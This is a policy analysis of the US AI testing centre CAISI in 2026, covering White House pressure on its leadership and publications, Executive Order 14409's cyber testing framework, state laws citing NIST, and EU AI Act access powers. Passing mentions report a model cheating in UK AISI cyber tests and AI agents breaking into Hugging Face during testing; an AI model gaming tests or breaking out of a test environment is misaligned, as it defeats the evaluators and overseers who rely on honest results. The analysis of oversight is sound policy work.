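In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. It did so after realising that he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a June Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

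It is fair to worry that a director might go easy on former colleagues at a company he tests, and that competitors might hesitate to show him their unreleased models. He can stay out of decisions about that company, but Burns's former employer, Anthropic, was one of CAISI's two main partners at the time, so he would have missed much of the centre's work.

However, the White House doesn't seem to have applied the same standard to people from other developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), and Transformer still listed him among the staff in July. A director has more authority than he does, but the difference in treatment still makes the feud with Anthropic a more plausible explanation than a general concern about conflicts of interest.

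Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over about a week later and resigned in July. The administration gave no reason. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His departure is therefore weak evidence of political pressure.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head and was already considering candidates for the permanent job. In November he was still running both NIST and CAISI. A part-time acting director is probably in a poor position to resist instructions from the White House.

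### The missing notice and the halted reports

The Commerce Department's notice about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared within a week of its publication on 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately explain. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI security. The agreements seem to have survived, so the removal probably affected what CAISI could say about its work more than the testing itself.

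In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials went further than the previous instruction and told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

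A short pause in publishing might have been sensible while the government designed classified tests of models' hacking abilities, because a detailed public report could have revealed what those tests would measure or helped attackers choose a model. But the agencies had only 60 days to design the tests, and in November the Associated Press was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

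The halt had at least one exception. NIST must have published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI after the June instruction, because the Chinese company Moonshot released that model in mid-July. CAISI's earlier public assessments included two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

The public can read CAISI's criticisms of Chinese models but seldom its criticisms of American ones. Confidentiality may explain much of this, since CAISI owes none to the Chinese developers. The pattern also fits CAISI's mission, which includes assessing foreign models and shielding American companies from foreign rules. CAISI may well treat competing American companies equally, but its mission does not require it to be neutral between American and foreign ones.

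Congress objected to the halt within weeks. The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, but Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked them to let CAISI work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA) and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

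Control over publication can make a tester look biased even if nobody changes a result. For example, CAISI might find the same weakness in models from two American companies, one of which is in a dispute with the White House. If officials release only the report on that company, every sentence in it may be true, but readers will wrongly conclude that its competitor's model is safer. No public evidence suggests that this has happened, but readers can't rule it out without seeing the unpublished reports.

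### A new name and a new reporting line

CAISI's latest name is weak evidence of political pressure on the centre, because Trump ordered all federal agencies to say "super intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the official term now covers both that and an ordinary chatbot. This is awkward for NIST, whose work includes getting people to use technical terms consistently. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still describes research, testing, guidelines and best practices, so the work seems unchanged.

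The change in reporting lines could matter more. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former officials who knew about the continuing discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

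In its statement, the White House pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced in October to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs NIST or CAISI. It isn't clear whether the force is the office that CAISI's staff now report to.

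Critics fear that the White House could change or soften CAISI's findings to please technology companies. The Associated Press reported no case of this. But an informal arrangement makes one hard to detect, because CAISI would still formally answer to NIST and the Commerce Department. If staff dropped a finding after a phone call from the White House, Congress might not know whom to ask about it.

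### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the 12 June order barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended public access worldwide, according to a court complaint by Protect Democracy (2026), a campaign group suing the government for documents. Anthropic presumably could not sort its users by nationality in that time. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this export control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

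The government then let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It did not publish their names or explain how it chose them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the safety concerns.

CAISI was close to these events but seems to have had little influence over them. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the suspension, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. Lutnick, whose department issued the order, apparently had less influence than some of the others.

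Fall had a larger part in what followed. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the next Monday, as the government looked for a way to restore access. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. CAISI may have helped establish what Anthropic needed to fix, but nobody has published its advice, so we can't tell how closely the government followed it.

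These events also weaken the argument that developers can safely show their models to a body without powers. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both part of the Commerce Department. There is no public evidence that CAISI's test led to the suspension, and the government had other sources of information about Mythos. Still, a developer now has to consider that it might give CAISI a model and, within days, receive an order from another part of the department.

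Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the company released the model more widely in July. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to restrict its models to partners the government had vetted. CAISI again had only a peripheral part in the delay and the approval that followed.

Five Democratic senators complained on 3 August about the handling of all three models. They called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that customers who fear losing access to American models without warning may switch to Chinese ones. They wanted Congress and the administration to write a public, technically grounded process into law.

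### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had been due to sign an earlier, more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on new models. CISA helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The three agencies had to create classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

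A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If it does, the government's window of up to 30 days begins, and the two sides choose the trusted partners who will receive the model next. This is meant to let operators of important systems, such as hospitals and banks, find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, about the tests and the voluntary arrangements, but the NSA's director need not do so about the threshold. A national security memorandum issued the same week also left CAISI out of a section on AI threats. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the order had called for. NDTV noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

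The NSA is well qualified to judge cyberattacks and can use intelligence that CAISI may not see. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the security agencies would still make the final decision.

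These centres don't rely on the developers for money, so they would be independent of them. They would be less independent of the government, because most of those the federation names work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They might catch a technical error but find it harder to resist political pressure. Published criteria would do more than the centres to limit favouritism, since a company the government turned down could compare itself with those it accepted.

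The order also has gaps unrelated to neutrality. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may cover too few models and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The service, which advises Congress, also suggests considering how the order to Anthropic might affect companies' compliance. It could make them more willing to volunteer, hoping to avoid the same treatment, or more cautious about what they reveal.

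*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August and that officials were discussing next steps. The White House did not release the document, the measurements it would use or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

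On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the list of participants and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. It sued on 1 September, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. Around the start of November, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

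CAISI may do more under the framework than the order suggests. In July, Transformer relayed reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role. Outsiders can't check this while the framework remains secret, nor can they tell whether CAISI would make its own technical judgements or run tests the NSA had designed.

| Decision in 2026 | Who appears to have decided | CAISI's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department, under pressure from White House and Treasury officials | Apparently tested the model beforehand |
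| Restoring access to them | Commerce Secretary, pressed by Bessent and Wiles | Its director held technical talks with Anthropic |
| Limiting, then approving, GPT-5.6 | White House offices | Peripheral |
| Setting the classified cyber threshold | NSA director | None in the order |
| Writing the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | NIST consulted, CAISI's role unpublished |

### Is UK AISI six or eight times richer?

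Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Most of the difference comes from what each outlet counts as CAISI's money.

The Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year that the government allocates to CAISI, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. That gives CAISI about $15 million this year, so "almost six times" as much implies a British budget of a little under $90 million.

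The two accounts therefore roughly agree that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million. A budget of $85 million, for instance, would be 8.5 times CAISI's regular allocation and about 5.7 times what CAISI can spend this year. The larger ratio is the better guide to permanent funding, because the loan will run out, while the smaller one is better for comparing how much testing the two can afford now.

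UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. This may help explain why companies credit it with finding more of the flaws they fix. CAISI's staff have a strong technical reputation, but a small team has to choose between testing American models for the government, assessing Chinese ones and developing new methods.

A small budget can also affect neutrality. CAISI has to rely more on developers for computing power and technical help than a richer tester would, and it may need them as political allies. In June, while the White House was restricting CAISI's publications, OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked with officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI may simply value good testers, but a tester that relies on a developer's lobbying to protect its budget has a reason to avoid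 offending that developer. A tester that relies too heavily on an industry consortium for its research might have a similar reason to avoid offending the consortium.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

Some people think bringing CAISI closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this. CAISI had technical knowledge of Anthropic's model but little influence on the people who could take it offline. Direct access to the White House might at least ensure that those people hear from the testers before they act.

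Britain's experience suggests that a tester can be close to its government and still publish unwelcome findings. UK AISI is part of a ministry, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director. It works with other public bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and, according to Transformer, has more influence across government than CAISI does. It still published its results on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

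British ministers may find embarrassing reports easier to tolerate because most of the companies involved are American, and a report that embarrasses OpenAI does less damage to Britain's industry than to America's. The Trump administration has more reason to keep these companies' weaknesses private because it wants them to beat Chinese companies. It also has a security reason to hide the weaknesses from attackers.

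By November, CAISI had gained no visible benefits from closeness. Its allocation was still $10 million, it had no permanent director and its research was still unpublished. It might be gaining influence in private, and the new arrangement was too recent to judge. Better evidence would be a formal role in release decisions, a larger budget, or a case in which officials changed their plans because of a CAISI test.

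CAISI could also advise the White House without taking instructions from it. It could brief officials privately on a dangerous model and still decide for itself how to test the model, what to conclude and which unclassified results to publish. If those officials can rewrite the briefing, they may get a convenient report but lose the independent judgement that made it useful.

### Which kind of neutrality could a law protect?

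CAISI has a better record of neutrality towards American companies than of independence from ministers. Five competing developers have agreements with it, and Anthropic kept its agreement through a serious dispute with the government. None of them appears to have publicly accused CAISI of helping a competitor. This is only moderate evidence of neutrality, since the companies have reasons not to criticise a partner and outsiders can't compare the tests.

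The lack of regulatory powers may have helped with the companies, but it did not stop the White House from intervening. CAISI's findings had become relevant to national security and to decisions worth large sums, and politicians can take an interest in such findings whether or not the tester has legal powers.

Giving CAISI regulatory powers wouldn't necessarily make it more independent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer law, yet its chairman helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. A founding statute doesn't guarantee protection either. Congress established CISA in 2018, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. NIST had existed by statute for half a century when the Commerce Secretary forced out its director in 1953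 after unwelcome tests of a battery additive called AD-X2. The secretary reinstated him when scientists protested.

A law that only made CAISI permanent, as several bills would, might help it recruit people who want a secure job. But it would not have kept Burns in his post or reversed the June halt to publication, because CAISI existed throughout.

To protect CAISI's independence, Congress would have to address those decisions directly. It could require CAISI to publish unclassified results within a set period and to tell congressional committees when it withholds a report and at whose request. It could specify who may appoint and dismiss the director, although the courts might not uphold strict limits on the president's power to dismiss officials. It could also bar anyone outside CAISI from changing its technical findings, while leaving the White House free to disagree with them.

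Neutrality towards companies needs different rules. CAISI could use the same core tests for comparable models, publish its methods where security allows, and keep staff out of decisions about their recent employers. With the rule about recent employers in place, Burns and the White House would have known before he started which work he could do. CAISI could adopt much of this without a statute, but a future director could drop it just as easily.

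Britain has the same weakness, though less visibly. UK AISI publishes more than CAISI, but it has no founding statute, and ministers could tell it to stop publishing.

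## How do regulators rely on the work of a body that cannot regulate?

NIST can't make rules for companies, but Congress, state legislatures, regulators and government buyers can write its work into their own requirements. They have done this for decades with technical standards. Relying on tests of frontier AI models is newer and harder, because the developer has to supply the model.

### From voluntary standard to binding rule

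A regulator can name an existing standard in its rules instead of writing a new one. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to provide hard hats that meet an industry standard, and its rule lists the acceptable editions by year. A committee wrote that standard, and employers were free to ignore it until the agency named it in a rule it can enforce with fines.

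The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and a White House instruction, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), both tell federal agencies to consider private-sector standards before writing their own, according to ANSI's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Revised Circular A-119* (2016). An agency can still write its own standard if the private one would be unlawful or impractical, but it has to explain why. NIST's staff sit on many of the committees that write these standards, so NIST's research can end up in a regulation that never mentions NIST. The European Union's AI Act also relies on standards written by outside committees.

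Congress has also made some of NIST's own standards compulsory for federal agencies. NIST drafts these federal information processing standards, and the Commerce Secretary approves them. Under one of them, an agency can use an encryption product to protect sensitive information only after an accredited laboratory has tested it and NIST and its Canadian partner have validated the result. Manufacturers submit their products and pay for the testing because they want to sell to the government. Private customers don't have to use validated products, though companies around the world use the encryption methods that won NIST's public competitions.

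NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Three years later, in May 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required every federal agency to use it to manage its cyber risks. The order relied on the president's existing authority over the agencies and gave NIST no new authority. The framework remained voluntary for private companies.

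### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

A state can reward companies for following NIST's guidance without requiring them to. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems and decide who is responsible for them, but it doesn't set a pass mark. In 2024 NIST added a companion guide for generative AI, which it calls a profile.

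Texas refers to that profile in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime. The state's attorney general enforces it and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. After that, a company can owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers incurable.

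Under this part of the law, substantially complying with NIST's profile protects a company only if it also discovered the violation through an internal review. Companies can get the same protection without using NIST's work by following another recognised risk framework.

Another part of the Texas defence, which may interest frontier developers more, protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. It doesn't specify who must do the testing, so a developer that learned of a violation from CAISI might qualify, much as the FAA's waiver covers pilots who report their own mistakes. But most of the Texas prohibitions depend on the company's intentions, whereas CAISI looks for dangerous abilities, so its findings would seldom reveal a violation. The law also doesn't explicitly require the company to fix what it discovers, though a court might be reluctant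 to protect one that did nothing.

Texas law refers to "the most recent version" of NIST's profile, so NIST can alter a legal defence in Texas by revising the profile, without a vote by Texan legislators. Federal regulations usually avoid this by adopting a particular edition of a standard. The Trump administration has directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that political rhetoric devalues NIST's work, though critics could argue that the deletions do too. If NIST made similar changes to the profile, a company might be able to keep its Texas defence while doing less about misinformation.

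A legislature can easily drop NIST's guidance, as Colorado's did. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies that use AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care. Companies could have demonstrated this by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and replaced the law before that date, so no company ever used this defence.

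The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't mention NIST. It requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and to offer human review of an adverse outcome where commercially reasonable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the old defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. A company that only has to send a notice doesn't need a risk framework to prove it was careful. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

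### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies directly to frontier developers. The largest must publish a safety framework describing how they have incorporated national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, according to the Governor of California (2025). The law lets these developers choose the standards.

But a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes. If it writes that it will test for chemical weapons risks using a particular NIST method, the state can hold it to that, and NIST's voluntary guidance becomes binding on that developer. This gives companies a reason to write about standards vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break.

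Frontier developers must also publish transparency reports on their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The largest must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. These disclosures could reveal that a developer had stopped working with outside evaluators, although the law doesn't require it to use any. Lawmakers acknowledged in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the risks.

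### The government as a customer

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI tools. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI to improve how agencies evaluate these tools. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose benchmarks, help interpret the results and carry out hands-on tests. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

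NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments", which here means testing a tool before an agency starts using it. By then, the public may have had the same model for months. Agencies will also get methods for checking how well a tool performs in use.

Purchasing gives the government some influence without a new law, since a company that wants a federal contract has a reason to accept testing. But CAISI doesn't decide what agencies buy. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked whether agencies were still using xAI's chatbot Grok after it had produced sexual images of people without their consent. Kratsios replied that he was not involved in purchasing decisions and that agencies should deal with employees who misused the tool. CAISI's methods could help an agency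 spot a bad product, but the agency would still have to be willing to reject it.

Large developers can also afford to lose some federal sales. Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails for the Pentagon even though refusing put its defence business at risk. A developer might similarly refuse a test it disliked.

### Standards can do without the model

None of these arrangements depends on a developer giving NIST an unreleased model. NIST can write a standard using published research, experiments on models that anyone can use, and comments from companies and academics. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in early 2026 CAISI asked for public comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, and started work with OpenMined, a non-profit, on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.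 All of this could have continued even if OpenAI and Anthropic had left their testing agreements.

Suppose NIST publishes a method for measuring how much a model helps someone write malicious software, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. Any regulator could use the method, and no developer could withdraw it. But a regulator who wanted to know whether OpenAI's next model was dangerous would need someone to run the test on it, and only OpenAI could allow that before the model's release.

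Results also go out of date faster than methods. A good method may work for several generations of models, whereas a result describes one version with one set of safeguards, and the developer may replace either within weeks. A regulator that relies on results therefore needs the developer to keep cooperating.

Still, a standards body that never tested frontier models would probably write worse standards. Someone who had never seen a model try to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in UK AISI's cyber tests, might write a scoring method that counts cheating as success. If CAISI lost access to new models, it could keep publishing methods, but they would probably become less suited to newer models.

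### A toolbox for regulators

Representative Jay Obernolte and Kratsios emphasised different parts of CAISI's work at the January hearing. Obernolte said its evaluations help create a toolbox for the regulators of particular industries, so that they don't all have to "reinvent the wheel" (*Transcript*, Lima-Strong, 2026). Kratsios thought it was most important for CAISI to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. MeriTalk reported that he agreed with Obernolte about codifying the centre, but in the transcript he praises CAISI's work without directly answering that question.

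Suppose several banks use the same frontier model to answer customers, and their regulator worries that someone could trick the model into revealing another person's account details. Under Obernolte's approach, CAISI could test the underlying model once and share the results, and the bank regulator would only have to check how each bank had set it up. If the bank regulator hired its own AI testers instead, the regulators of hospitals and airlines might also need testers for much the same models.

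If CAISI concentrated on standards, it would publish a method for testing such chatbots, and the banks or their regulator would run the test. They could do this without the developer opening an unreleased model, but they would need skilled staff and might miss a weakness that shows up only with the safeguards off.

The two men may not disagree much. Government Executive (2026) reported that Kratsios also sees a role for NIST and CAISI in "advanced metrology on model evaluation", the science of measuring what models do. He favours separate rules for different uses of AI over a single set of rules for everything. Separate rules would give industry regulators more work and more need for shared tools. In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, he told the House science committee that testing and evaluating models was important work that needed resources,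 according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

Both approaches are useful, but Obernolte's depends much more on the developers. In January he singled out CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek for praise, but CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without permission. A toolbox that included closed American models would depend on agreements that developers can leave. Confidentiality terms might also stop CAISI from giving a bank regulator the details it needed. The June 2026 House draft would add another obstacle by limiting regulatory use of developers' information.

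Other agencies already take part in some CAISI tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. But Obernolte's toolbox is still mostly a plan, since there seems to be no public case of an industry regulator basing a rule or penalty on CAISI's test of an American model.

### How Britain uses UK AISI's findings

Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and communications. UK AISI gives ministers and officials technical evidence, but much of its advice is private, so it's hard to link a decision to a particular test.

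The clearest public example came after UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, when the National Cyber Security Centre advised against trusting cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier. The centre can't fine anyone for ignoring this advice. But a financial regulator could ask a bank why it was still relying on a 2025 assessment, and might be able to act under its existing rules if the bank had no good answer.

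In that case OpenAI would have supplied the model and the bank would have to make the changes. This is probably the easiest way for a regulator to use voluntary test results, because the developer has less reason to fear them. It may dislike the publicity, but it doesn't face a penalty.

Under the MPs' November proposal, where such evidence could block a release, the developer would have much more to lose from an honest test.

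### Relying on access that can disappear

A regulator that depends on voluntary testing may not have results when it needs them. Suppose a health regulator lets hospitals use only frontier models that UK AISI has tested before release. The rule works until a developer releases a model without giving the institute access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If the regulator bans the new model, patients may lose a useful tool because of a decision by the developer or the US government. If it makes an exception, or accepts a test of an earlier model, developers learn that they can skip the test.

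The government can also cut off the results. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A state regulator that had planned to rely on them would have had to find another source, even if every developer was still cooperating.

Regulators could partly solve this by making the seller responsible for getting its product tested, as the encryption rules do. A health regulator could accept results from any qualified laboratory that used NIST's method. It would then matter less if UK AISI lost access to one model, and the developer would have a commercial reason to submit its model somewhere. But private laboratories generally can't match a government tester's knowledge of classified threats. The developer would also choose and pay the laboratory, which might make the laboratory reluctant to fail the model.

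### When findings lead to penalties

Even if access were reliable, developers could become less open when regulators act on what testers find. If a regulator regularly punished companies on the basis of CAISI's reports, sharing a model would become riskier, and a developer might refuse, as in the earlier invented example.

A regulator might be able to get CAISI's reports from the developer instead of from CAISI. After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can ask a company for the measurements it uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and other relevant documents. These might include CAISI's findings if the company has a copy. A developer worried about such requests could ask testers to put less in writing, but that would make it harder for its engineers to fix the problems.

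There is more evidence for the first danger than for the second. UK AISI has lost early access to a leading model, and CAISI has had to stop publishing. No regulator is known to have fined a developer because of either institute's findings, so nobody knows how developers would react. The closest case is the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June, although no public evidence links it to CAISI's test. None of the five developers is known to have left its agreement with CAISI after the order.

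A regulator could reduce the risk to trust by penalising developers for failing to fix a flaw rather than for having one. For example, it could promise not to penalise a developer for a serious flaw that CAISI found if the developer fixed it within 60 days. Developers would still have a reason to let testers look for flaws, and a stronger reason to fix them. But CAISI would have to tell the regulator when a developer missed the deadline, so developers could no longer assume that every finding would stay private.

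## What do legal powers of access look like where they exist?

The European Union has the access power that CAISI and UK AISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a general-purpose AI model for testing and fine a developer that refuses. But by early December there was no public sign that it had used this power on any model. American crash investigators have had compulsory access for much longer. They can demand evidence from manufacturers but can't order them to change anything.

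### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gets its powers from the EU's 2024 AI Act and exercises them through its AI Office. Developers' duties under the act began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to be used in sequence: requesting information, evaluating a model and requiring changes. The Commission can fine developers that fail to comply at any of these stages.

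| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to check a developer's compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and request access to it | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, safety measures, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" |
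| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | When the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure |

A systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses one, and all the leading frontier models exceed that threshold.

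The official text in the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Commission to ask a developer for documents before testing its model if the Commission only wants to know whether the developer is obeying the law. If it is investigating a systemic risk, it can go straight to testing, in particular after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. In both cases the AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. A request for access must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fine for refusing.

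The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, describes testers' rights in more detail. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not slow or limit the connection in a way that seriously hampers the tests, and the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

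On paper, the European Commission's powers go well beyond the known American and British agreements. CAISI has to negotiate for a model without safeguards, whereas the Commission can specify that version and a date. When CAISI tests a model on a developer's servers, the developer can watch how it does so, but the EU rules let the Commission prevent that.

The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object in writing to an expert it thinks is biased. These rules could exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, because private testing firms often work for the developers.

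Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern. The article does not explicitly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, though a court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily if the model appears at first sight to break the law.

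The maximum fine grows with turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover equals the €15 million limit. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so the Commission wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

### Can the Commission test a model before its release?

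It's unclear whether the Commission could demand access to a model that a developer is still testing privately. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. According to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a report by the German technology site Hardwareluxx, legal experts therefore doubted that the act covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which happened during tests.

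A Commission official took a broader view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this reading. Even if a court accepts it, the Commission would gain authority over such a model only after it had done harm.

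The European power allows deeper access than the voluntary agreements, but may apply later. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release because OpenAI agreed. The European Commission could demand far more access to Astra once it was on sale in Europe, but might have no right to the unreleased model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers must assess some risks before they launch a model, but that doesn't give the Commission's own testers access at that stage.

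### Cooperation before compulsion

The Commission gave developers a cooperative way to meet their duties, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties the code explains whether or not they sign. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models.

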